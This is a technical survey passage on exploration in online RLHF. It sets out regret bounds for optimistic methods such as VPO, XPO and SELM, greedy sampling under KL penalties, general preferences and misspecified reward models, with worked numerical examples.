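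Counting options is useless for a language model, which has far too many possible responses to try each one. The learner has to generalise from the responses it has seen, and the eluder dimension measures how hard this is for its class of reward functions. Given a small number ε, a new response is predictable from earlier ones if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the earlier ones add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no response is predictable from those before it. For comparisons, the definition uses pairs of responses and the differences between their rewards.

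For K unrelated options, the eluder dimension is about K, since knowing one option's reward doesn't help predict the others. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) notes that for linear functions of d features it is of order d·log(B/ε), where B bounds the size of the functions. A reward model that only counts words has d = 1, so one informative comparison determines most of what it can learn, no matter how many responses exist.

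Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh use a close relative of this dimension, written D here, to bound the squared widths. Up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^2\ \lesssim\ \Gamma D,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\ \le\ \sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^2}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\Gamma D\,T}.$$

The number Γ describes the size of the confidence set. It is of order log |𝓡| for a finite class and d for a class with d parameters. For linear rewards, both Γ and D are of order d, which gives the familiar d√T. With comparison feedback, the flat parts of the logistic curve introduce the factor exponential in R from the previous section. The squared widths add up to only a logarithmic amount, which is the starting point for the faster rates in the next section.

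Optimism can be an inefficient way to explore. *The End of Optimism?* (2016) constructs linear bandit problems on which the long-run regret of an optimistic algorithm exceeds the best achievable regret by an arbitrarily large factor. An optimistic learner stops picking an option once the data show that it is poor, even when trying it would reveal which of two good options is better. This may be less of a problem in online RLHF, because the second response usually doesn't count towards regret and the learner can choose it purely for information.

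### Putting the bonus into the fit

To compute U for a single response, the learner must search all the reward functions that fit the data. For a neural network, nobody knows how to do this exactly, and training several reward models to see where they disagree takes a lot of compute. Three papers from May 2024 avoid computing U in nearly the same way, by biasing the whole fit towards reward functions that imply a high value.

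Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), state the idea in terms of rewards. Let J\*(r) be the regularised value that the best policy would achieve if r were the true reward. In each round the learner chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\ \Big\{\text{log-likelihood of the comparisons under } r\ +\ \alpha\,J^*(r)\Big\},$$

where α sets the strength of the optimism. The true reward, r\*, is one of the candidates, so r̂ must score at least as well as it does. Rearranged, this means

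$$J^*(r^*)-J^*(\hat r)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\text{log-likelihood}(\hat r)-\text{log-likelihood}(r^*)\Big].$$

If the value under r̂ is lower than the value under the true reward, r̂ must fit the comparisons better. It can fit only slightly better by chance, so the value estimate is optimistic up to a small error. The learner gets this optimism without computing a confidence interval.

J\*(r) still looks hard to calculate, since it involves a best policy. The rearranged Gibbs formula removes the difficulty. For the Gibbs policy π_r, the quantity r − β log(π_r/π_ref) equals β log Z for every response, so the learner can average it over any distribution it likes. Cen and colleagues choose a fixed "calibration" policy π_cal and set the undetermined constant so that rewards average zero under it. Then

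$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In the original example with three responses and β = 0.5, a uniform calibration policy shifts the rewards to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The formula gives J\* ≈ 0.154, which is the earlier 0.654 minus the shift of 0.5.

Substituting this into the fit gives an objective for the policy alone:

$$\max_\pi\ \big[\text{DPO log-likelihood}\big]\ -\ \underbrace{\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{optimism}}.$$

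The first part is the ordinary DPO objective. The optimism part lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy commonly gives. Probabilities must add up to 1, so some other responses become more likely. Raising the probability of a response that comparisons already show is bad worsens the fit to those comparisons, so the extra probability goes mostly to responses that people have not yet compared.

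### XPO

The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, XPO, draws one response in each round from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. Its objective uses those second responses directly:

$$\max_\pi\ \big[\text{DPO log-likelihood}\big]\ -\ \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A once in 10,000 responses, so both responses in the first round are almost certainly B. Comparing B with itself gives the same likelihood under every policy, so online DPO has no basis for changing its policy. XPO's second term lowers the probability of B, which must raise the probability of A, so the learner probably tries A in the second round.

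The theorem needs three assumptions besides Bradley-Terry labels. The best policy must lie in the policy class Π (realizability). No policy in the class may differ too much from the reference policy: |log(π/π_ref)| must be at most V/β for some number V, which is usually comparable to R. And the class must have a finite coverability coefficient,

$$C_{\rm cov}=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

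where μ can be any distribution over responses. Coverability asks whether a single dataset could have represented all the policies in the class reasonably well. The learner doesn't need to have that dataset or know μ. In the example, a dataset with equal shares of A and B gives a coefficient of at most 2. The reference policy's own data would give about 10,000, because the best policy gives A almost always.

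Under these assumptions, regret is at most of order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{C_{\rm cov}\,T\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)}\ \log T,$$

or R·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·T) if V is comparable to R and one ignores logarithms. Xie and colleagues state the theorem for the best of the policies from all rounds. Their proof bounds the average gap over rounds, so the regret bound follows. As usual, it leaves out the second response.

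The proof rests on an exact formula for the value gap. Let e(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) be the error of the reward that policy π implies. Then, for a single prompt,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\log\pi-\log\pi^*\big]+\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[e]\Big).$$

The first term is small or negative if π gives the reference policy's responses less probability than π\* does, and XPO's optimism term reduces this quantity. The bracket measures how badly π predicts reward differences between its own responses and the reference policy's. Past comparisons keep these errors small on earlier policies' responses. Coverability limits how often the errors can be large on a new policy's responses, much as the eluder dimension does for reward functions.

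The learner minimises the first term and the past squared errors together. Both are zero for the best policy, so the learner's total exceeds zero by at most the sampling error. Choosing α of order 1/√T then balances the two parts and gives the √T rate.

The bound lacks the factor exponential in 1/β that online DPO cannot avoid in the bad example. It still has a factor of e^(2R), which Chen and colleagues later removed.

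VPO's proved guarantee is weaker. For rewards linear in d features, with weight vectors of length at most C, Cen and colleagues bound regret by

$$\tilde O\!\left(e^{\,2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T}\right),$$

where κ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. Setting the other factors to 1, the bound falls below T itself only after about 26 billion rounds. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and Xie and colleagues warn that this can stop exploration at small β even if the reference policy covers the good responses.

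### SELM

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), start by adding the highest reward that any response could get, α·max r(x, y), to the reward fit. They then measure that reward relative to the reference policy's average and subtract a KL penalty. The result is VPO's objective with the reference policy as π_cal:

$$\max_\pi\ \big[\text{DPO log-likelihood}\big]\ -\ \alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

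The gradient of the added term pushes down the log-probability of each response the policy samples, with a weight of π_ref/π. This weight equals exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ is the reward that the policy implies. A response that is half as likely as under the reference policy gets a weight of 2, and one that is twice as likely gets a weight of 0.5. The policy therefore moves away from responses with low implied rewards faster than from those with high ones.

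Zhang and colleagues also prove √T regret, using a proof they credit to Xie and colleagues. Their bound has a factor of exp(R_max), where R_max limits |log(π/π_ref)| rather than the reward. For the reference policy that gives A once in 10,000 responses, this factor is about 10,000, so the theorem guarantees little in the case where exploration is needed.

### What the experiments found in 2024

Each paper compared its method with iterative DPO, which has no optimism term. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the last of three rounds:

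| Method | Starting model | With optimism | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 29.4% | 27.3% |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 33.2% |

The gains are at most about 2 points. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Chen and colleagues later also measured an advantage of about 2 points for XPO, so a small real effect is plausible. XPO was behind DPO after the first round, with 22.1% against DPO's 23.3%, and ahead after the second, as one would expect if exploration lowers performance at first. VPO instead had its best result, 22.5%, after the first round, and DPO had caught up by the third.

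XPO also raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 73.5% to 76.0%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 72.9%.

Only Cen and colleagues measured regret itself, in small simulated problems with known rewards. In one, a bandit had ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable α had slightly more regret than a purely greedy fit in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise posts, VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. The fluctuations grew with α.

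The choice of α matters in the larger experiments too. Zhang and colleagues found that α = 0.0001 makes SELM behave almost exactly like DPO, while a large α makes it too optimistic to be useful.

### What the practical versions keep

All three regret theorems assume that the learner finds the exact optimum of its objective over the whole class in every round. For DPO with log-linear policies, this problem is convex. Adding the optimism term makes it non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as β shrinks. The problem becomes convex again when β is larger than about R, but then the best policy stays so close to the reference policy that exploration matters little. Gradient descent on a language model is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

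The experiments differ from the analysed algorithms in other ways. XPO's theory still holds for large batches, and Xie and colleagues kept the original reference policy throughout. But they drew training pairs from the current policy, the scheme they warn about in their own analysis. SELM resets the reference policy after each round, which weakens the penalty, and its training pairs mix the model's new responses with old ones from a fixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse a somewhat different algorithm from the one they ran.

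The theorems also set α using R, the coverability coefficient and the size of the policy class. These are unknown for language models, so experimenters tune α on benchmarks. No regret bound therefore covers the trained models. The experiments still use the same objective, which gives a reason to expect the policy to try responses that online DPO would neglect.

### Separating exploration from the main policy

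Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (PbPO), keeps the confidence set and gives up optimism for the main policy. The main policy maximises its improvement over the previous round's policy under the least favourable reward function in the set:

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\text{confidence set}}\ \Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{k-1}}[r]\Big).$$

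This pessimism alone would leave unfamiliar responses untried, so a second policy, the enhancer, explores. Like Xiong and colleagues' exploratory policy, it makes the comparison as uncertain as possible, but here the comparison is with a response from the previous round's policy.

Because the main policy has the best worst case, its value gap is at most the uncertainty about how much the best policy would improve on the previous one. The enhancer is chosen to maximise uncertainty of this kind, so its improvement is at least as uncertain as the best policy's. The gap can therefore be large only in rounds where the new comparison is very informative, and the sum of the gaps again grows like the square root of the number of rounds.

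Jia defines regret without a KL penalty and proves bounds for two kinds of linear reward model, where K is the number of rounds and H the length of a response in tokens:

| Reward model | Upper bound for PbPO | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | κd√K | d√K |
| A score for each token, added up | κdH^(3/2)√K | dH√K |

In this table, κ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve, as in Li and colleagues' bound. Ignoring κ and logarithmic factors, the bound for whole responses is the best possible, and the bound for tokens is too large by a factor of at most √H, which is 10 for a response of 100 tokens. Token scores make learning harder because each position has its own d weights, but a comparison yields only one bit about the whole response.

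The practical version replaces the hard limit of the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly. It alternates gradient steps for the policy and the reward model, whereas the regret proof assumes an exact solution to the max-min problem. Jia reports better accuracy than earlier preference-based methods on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

### Random exploration when outcomes are uncertain

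In a single response, each token extends the text, so the learner knows what its choices lead to. Other problems have several steps with random outcomes, such as a conversation with unpredictable user replies. Xie and colleagues doubt that the DPO objective works for these problems without changes, because the exact link between a policy and its implied reward no longer holds for each sequence of events.

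Ordinary bonuses also fail because each label compares two whole episodes. The uncertainty therefore belongs to an entire sequence of events, which the learner doesn't yet know when it chooses its first action. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, instead add random noise to the estimated values. They draw the noise from a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions, and make it larger where data are sparse. In some episodes, the noise raises the estimated value of a neglected course of action enough for the learner to try it. The learner can add the noise at each step without knowing how the episode will end.

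They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are smooth functions of a known type, described by a kernel. Regret is the average loss of the two policies compared, without a KL penalty, and after K episodes with one label each it is of order

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(p-1)^2}{2p(p+1)}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where p > 1 increases with the smoothness of the functions. For p = 10 the exponent is 0.63, and for very smooth functions it approaches the usual ½. For p = 2 it is 0.92, which is barely better than linear: after a million episodes, with constants set to 1, the average gap would still be 0.32.

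The algorithm runs in time polynomial in K, whereas several earlier methods for multi-step preference learning search the whole policy space. The constants in its regret bound still depend on the flattest part of the logistic curve. If each step gives up to one point of reward, the total rewards of two episodes can differ by as much as the number of steps, so the factor exponential in the reward range becomes exponential in episode length.

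## How the KL penalty makes exploration cheaper

The √T proofs for optimism don't use the KL penalty. Later proofs use it to reduce the regret bound from order √T to order log T. With the penalty, a small error ε in the reward model adds only about ε² to the regret per round.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

Without a penalty, the learner always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. If response A is better than response B by 0.1, but A is underestimated and B overestimated by just over 0.05 each, the learner switches entirely to B and loses 0.1 in every round, which is of the same order as the error.

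With the penalty, the Gibbs policy shifts gradually as the estimates change. The best policy maximizes J, and J is flat near its maximum, so a small shift away from that policy lowers J very little.

To make this exact, let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error in the estimated reward of response y, leaving out the prompt. Now scale all the errors by a number s between 0 and 1, and let π_s be the Gibbs policy of the reward r + s·e. Then π₀ is the best policy π\* and π₁ is the learner's policy. The value gap of π_s is β KL(π_s, π\*), which works out to

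$$G(s)=s\,\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[e]-\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\exp(\eta s\,e)\big].$$

The derivative of the last term is the average error under π_s, which cancels part of the derivative of the first term. What remains is s times the rate at which the average error changes. Increasing s moves probability towards responses with high errors, and the average error rises at a rate of η times its variance. So

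$$G'(s)=\eta\,s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(e).$$

The gap is zero at s = 0, and adding up the derivative from 0 to 1 gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_1)=\eta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(e)\,ds\ \le\ \eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[e^2\big],$$

where π′ is one of the policies π_s. Wang and colleagues prove the inequality in this form. The integral would allow an extra factor of ½, which they don't need.

In the example with three responses, β is 0.5, so η is 2. The reward model that swaps A and B has errors of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The inequality limits the loss to about 0.455, and the actual loss is 0.210. If the errors are a tenth as large, the actual loss falls to 0.0019, less than a hundredth of its earlier value.

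### Logarithmic regret with optimism

If the reward errors shrink like 1/√t, their squares shrink like 1/t and add up to about log T over T rounds. With η = 2 and errors of exactly 1/√t, the total loss after a million rounds is at most 29. If the loss in each round equaled the error itself, the total would be about 2,000.

This argument has a gap. The inequality averages the squared error over responses from π′, but past data limit the error only on responses that earlier policies generated.

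Zhao and colleagues close the gap with optimism. In their algorithm, KL-UCB, the learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each response and uses the Gibbs policy of a raised estimate U, which is a least-squares fit plus a bonus b. With high probability, every error U − r is positive or zero. Moving from r to U then shifts probability towards the responses with the largest errors, and the average squared error is highest at the end of the path, under the policy the learner actually uses:

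$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\ \le\ \eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_t}\big[(U-r)^2\big]\ \le\ 4\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_t}\big[b^2\big].$$

Because the learner samples its next response from this same policy, the squared bonuses add up to a limited total, as they did in the √T proof. With N candidate reward functions, rewards between 0 and 1, eluder dimension d and failure probability δ, Zhao and colleagues get

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\big(\eta\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

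The eluder dimension in this bound can itself grow with log T, as it does when rewards are linear in known features, so the full bound may contain log² T.

The √T proof was looser because it used only the inequality J_U(π\*) ≤ J_U(π_t). The value-gap identity, with U as the true reward, shows that J_U(π_t) exceeds J_U(π\*) by exactly β KL(π\*, π_t). Earlier analyses dropped this term and so lost the benefit of the penalty.

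Zhao and colleagues extend the result to tasks with H steps and random outcomes, where regret is of order ηH²d·log(NTH/δ) and N now also counts the possible bonus functions. In their proof, they replace the best policy with the learned one, one step at a time, so the inequality applies to each replacement as a one-step problem. Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order ηd, up to logarithmic factors, for an optimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model instead of from numerical rewards.

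### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Optimism requires the learner to compute a bonus for every response, which is very difficult for a language model. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that the learner can omit the bonus and still achieve logarithmic regret.

Their argument starts from how little a Gibbs policy can differ from the reference policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(ηr) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does the normalising constant Z. Every Gibbs policy therefore satisfies

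$$e^{-\eta}\ \le\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\ \le\ e^{\eta}.$$

It follows that the probabilities that two Gibbs policies give to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η).

So the learner can't completely stop trying a response, however badly it underestimates its reward. If the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time, every Gibbs policy gives it at least 0.14% of the time when η = 2. When η = 10, the guaranteed minimum falls to about one in 2.2 million.

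Greedy sampling explores through this built-in randomness, and it still draws its second response from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues' proof implies a regret bound of order ηe^(2η)·d, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with more elaborate exploration.

An exact DPO fit gives the same policy, so the guarantee also covers a version of online DPO that has no optimism term and samples its second response from the reference policy.

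### A proof without the eluder dimension

Wu and colleagues' bound still contains the eluder dimension, which can be huge for a flexible reward model. Wang and colleagues removed it in September 2026. For the same greedy algorithm, they prove

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\Big(\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\Big).$$

The proof has three steps and is easiest to follow for numerical rewards. The first step uses the squared-error inequality to show that the loss in round t is at most ηS_t, where S_t is the average squared error of the current estimate under the in-between policy π′ in that round.

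Next, the proof limits S_t using past data. The least-squares estimate fits the observed rewards at least as well as the true reward function does. With probability at least 1 − δ, this means that in every round

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\big[(\hat r_t-r)^2\big]\ \le\ 72\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta},$$

where π_i is the policy from round i. The right-hand side stays the same as data accumulate, so the average squared error over past policies falls like 1/t. To transfer this to π′, Wang and colleagues use the probability ratio. Both π′ and π_i are Gibbs policies, so the squared error under π′ is at most e^(2η) times the squared error under π_i. Averaging over all past rounds gives

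$$S_t\ \le\ \frac{72\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$

Finally, they add up the rounds. The sum of 1/(t − 1) is at most 1 + log T, and S₁ is at most 1, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \le\ \eta+72\,\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,(1+\log T)\,\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$

The proof doesn't need the eluder dimension because past data always provide some information about the new policy's responses. Every past policy gave each response at least e^(−2η) times the probability that the new policy gives it.

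With comparisons, the learner knows only differences in reward. The variance of the error under π′ is at most the average squared error in the reward difference between a response from π′ and one from the reference policy. Since the second response already comes from the reference policy, the probability ratio applies only to the first, and the bound has the same order.

The middle step fails without realizability. If the true reward is not among the N candidates, the best candidate can fit the data worse than the true reward does, and its squared error may stop shrinking. An error that never falls below ε can add as much as about ηε² to the regret in every round, so regret can grow linearly. Zhao et al. and Wu et al. also assume realizability. The squared-error inequality doesn't need it, so it is still useful in the next section, where realizability fails.

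### How large the exponential factor is

The factor e^(2η) is about 55 at η = 2 and about 485 million at η = 10. The other constants are also large. With five candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the full bound for numerical rewards falls below T after about 7 million rounds at η = 2 and about 1.4 quadrillion rounds at η = 10.

If rewards go up to R instead of 1, the factor becomes e^(2ηR). An agreement rate of 70% between labellers suggested a typical reward difference of about 1.5, so R would be at least that large. With β = 0.1, the factor would be at least e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. For penalties this weak, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of comparisons.

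The proof is probably too pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible ratio in every round, although later policies should all be close to the best one and therefore to each other. But a small example shows that some exponential dependence on η is real.

Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions. The true one assigns a reward of 1 to A and 0 to B, while the other assigns 0 to both. The reference policy produces A with probability e^(−η/2). Until the learner compares A with B, both functions fit the data equally well. A greedy learner that starts with the wrong function keeps using the reference policy and loses about 0.5 per round. On average, it waits about ½e^(η/2) rounds for A to appear, which is 74 rounds at η = 10 and 1.6 million at η = 30. An optimistic learner would produce A almost every time from the first round.

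### When optimism gives the better bound

Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is better than the optimistic one when e^(2η)·log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. For a million rounds, Wang and colleagues' condition gives these thresholds:

| η | β | e^(2η) | Greedy bound is better if the eluder dimension exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 102 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 55 | 754 |
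| 5 | 0.2 | 22,000 | 304,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 485 million | 6.7 billion |

For a reward model that is linear in 4,096 features, the eluder dimension is roughly 4,096 times a logarithm. The logarithms roughly cancel, and greedy sampling has the better bound for η up to about 4.2.

As the penalty weakens further, optimism loses its logarithmic rate too. Wang and colleagues summarise the optimistic guarantee as

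$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\tilde O\Big(\min\big\{\eta\,d,\ \sqrt{d\,T}\big\}\Big),$$

so √T returns once η exceeds about √(T/d). With d = 100 and a million rounds, this happens at η = 100. An error of ε costs at most about ηε² by the new inequality and about ε by the old one. The new inequality is therefore better only for errors smaller than 1/η, which is β. If β is tiny, the learner may spend the whole run getting its errors down to that size.

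Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off in a small synthetic problem with numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran greedy sampling and KL-UCB for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η. At large η, it sometimes kept choosing poor responses, and KL-UCB had lower regret.

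The experiment supports the predicted ordering but can't test the size of the bound. At η = 1 and δ = 0.05, the greedy theorem limits regret to about 156,000, but regret over 5,000 rounds can't exceed 2,500. Learning the reward was also far easier than it would be for text, because the true reward was one of only five candidates.

Optimistic algorithms can also choose poor comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves lower bounds for existing optimistic sampling schemes and proposes a new scheme that targets the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. For a single prompt with a fixed set of responses, its regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with constants polynomial in all the parameters. The bound avoids an exponential constant but loses the logarithmic rate, since the exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1.

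### How close these bounds are to the best possible

In the simplest version of the problem, a single prompt has K unrelated responses and the learner observes noisy numerical rewards. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, nearly settle this case. Up to logarithmic factors in K and 1/δ, their bounds are:

| Penalty | Upper bound for KL-UCB | Lower bound for any algorithm |
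|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK log² T | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

Realizability holds automatically here, because the learner estimates each response's reward separately. For a language model, though, K would be astronomically large.

For the upper bound, Ji and colleagues start from the squared-error inequality. After a response has been tried n times, its squared bonus is of order (log T)/n. Summing 1/n over the tries of all K responses gives about K log T, and the log T in the bonus brings the total to about K log² T. The general bound of Zhao and colleagues would have given K² instead of K.

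The lower bound uses problems in which half of the responses have rewards a small amount Δ above or below ½. After t rounds, a learner has tried a typical response about t/K times, so it can't reliably detect a difference of Δ = √(K/t). Under a strong penalty and a uniform reference policy, each response has a probability of about 1/K, so each mistake adds about ηΔ²/K to the loss. The number of mistakes is proportional to K, so the loss in round t is of order ηΔ² = ηK/t. The sum of these losses again grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

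This calculation uses a different Δ in each round, but the rewards in a real problem stay fixed. Ji and colleagues address this by drawing the rewards from a continuous range, so at every stage some pairs of problems are still hard to tell apart.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log T. Ji and colleagues suspect that this factor comes mainly from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability in all rounds. It matters at realistic sizes. With K = 10, η = 10, a million rounds and all constants set to 1, the lower bound is about 690 and the logarithmic upper bound is about 19,000. An optimistic learner satisfies the √(KT log T) bound at any η, and that bound is only about 11,800. The logarithmic guarantee is therefore weaker here, even though η is far below the threshold of 316.

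Ji and colleagues also ran simulations with four responses and a million rounds, both without a penalty and with one at η = 5, 20, 100 and 500. For each η, they varied the reward differences and recorded the highest regret. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, more so for smaller η.

A learner can have low regret in this sense without giving the best responses. In the three-response example, the policy that is best under the penalty has an expected reward of 0.788, while always answering A would give 1. A learner that uses this policy for 1,000 rounds has zero regret with the penalty but a regret of about 212 without it.

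### Learning which response is best

Some developers use a reward model only to pick the best of several candidate responses. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) therefore measures how much reward the learner loses by always picking the response with the highest estimated reward. If the errors in the estimated rewards in the three-response example are −0.05, 0.05 and 0, response A still has the highest estimate, so this loss is zero even though the Gibbs policy is slightly wrong.

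Kang proves that, for greedy online RLHF, the expected total of these losses stays bounded however long the run lasts, because a wrong choice of the top response becomes exponentially unlikely once the learner has enough data. The learner can draw all the responses it compares from its current policy.

Besides realizability, the theorem requires that for every candidate reward function, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. Language models can usually phrase a good answer in many nearly equivalent ways, so this assumption is doubtful for open-ended text. The assumption is more plausible when the learner chooses from a short list of distinct answers. Kang also doesn't calculate the size of the total.

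### Preferences without a single reward

When preferences run in a cycle, theorists define the best policy through a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is the chance that its policy beats the second player's, minus its own KL penalty and plus the second player's penalty. At the equilibrium, both players use the same policy, and neither can gain by changing it. Regret measures how far the learner's payoff against its strongest opponent falls below the equilibrium payoff.

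The equilibrium policy has the Gibbs form, except that a response's reward is replaced by its average probability of beating that same policy. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the limits on probability ratios still apply. Wu and colleagues used this to prove the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences, whereas earlier results implied a √T bound. Wang and colleagues improved the bound for greedy sampling to order ηe^(3η)·log T·log(NT/δ), where N is the number of candidate preference functions. They also proved a version with ηe^η·d, which is better when the eluder dimension d is small.

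Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the exponential factor by assuming more about the preferences and the data. Each response has d known features φ, and

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\varphi(y_1)^{\top}\,\Theta\,\varphi(y_2)\big),$$

where the unknown matrix Θ changes sign when transposed. This guarantees that the chances of y₁ beating y₂ and of y₂ beating y₁ add up to 1. The model can represent cycles with only two features. If A, B and C are unit vectors at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and Θ has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 85% of the time.

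For this model, Lee and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of the squared error in Θ. Their proof works for any penalty that is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive level. Fast rates are therefore not special to the KL penalty. Greedy sampling has regret of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta\,d^4(\log T)^2}{C_{\min}},\ \frac{d^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right\},$$

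leaving out the constants of the logistic curve and a further logarithm in the √T term. The second response comes from a known exploration policy, and C_min measures how well that policy covers the direction in which it provides the least data. It can be at most 1/d. With ten features and the best possible coverage, d⁴/C_min is 100,000, a level that e^(3η) exceeds from about η = 3.8. For large d, Lee and colleagues also analyse a learner that explores for a fixed period and then stops. Its regret grows at least as fast as √T, but it depends on d almost only through C_min.

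*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for an optimistic algorithm with Bradley-Terry preferences under a broad family of penalties that includes KL. The bound is again the product of η, the eluder dimension and a logarithm, multiplied by a constant that depends on the penalty. The constant is 1 for the usual KL penalty and at most 1 if the learner adds a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large departures from the reference policy more heavily. For forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, the constant is the largest ratio of a candidate policy's probability to the reference policy's, which can be very large when η is large.

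## When the reward model cannot represent the true reward

The logarithmic bounds assume realizability, which fails in the example with three responses if the reward model must be a linear function of length. Let C, A and B have lengths 0, 1 and 2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, and no linear function of length fits all three.

The scores such a model learns depend on which responses the data cover. If people compare only A with C, the fit favours longer answers and ranks B first. If they compare only A with B, the fit favours shorter answers and ranks C first, although C is the worst. If the learner instead observes numerical rewards for all three equally often, the least-squares fit gives scores of 0.25 for C, 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. At β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy for these scores loses 0.133 per round. More data of the same kind never reduce this loss, so regret grows linearly.

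Ordinary confidence intervals measure only sampling noise, so they do not reveal that the model is wrong. If each observation has a standard deviation of 1, then after 400 observations of each response the interval for A (two standard errors either way) runs from 0.44 to 0.56. The true reward is 1, and more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. An optimistic learner's raised estimate for A is then below the true reward, and the proof that optimism limits regret fails at its first inequality. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with only two options and a simple nonlinear reward, on which an established bandit algorithm fails.

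### Adding the model's error to the bonus

Hong and colleagues extend KL-UCB, the optimistic algorithm with logarithmic regret, to this situation. They measure misspecification by the largest error of the best function in the class:

$$\zeta=\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{x,y}\ \big|R(x,y)-r(x,y)\big|.$$

For the length model, the best line gives C, A and B scores of 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Each score is wrong by 0.375, so ζ = 0.375. The definition is strict because a single badly scored response can determine ζ. It also counts harmless errors. If the class contains only the true reward plus 0.3, then ζ = 0.3, but the Gibbs policy is still optimal.

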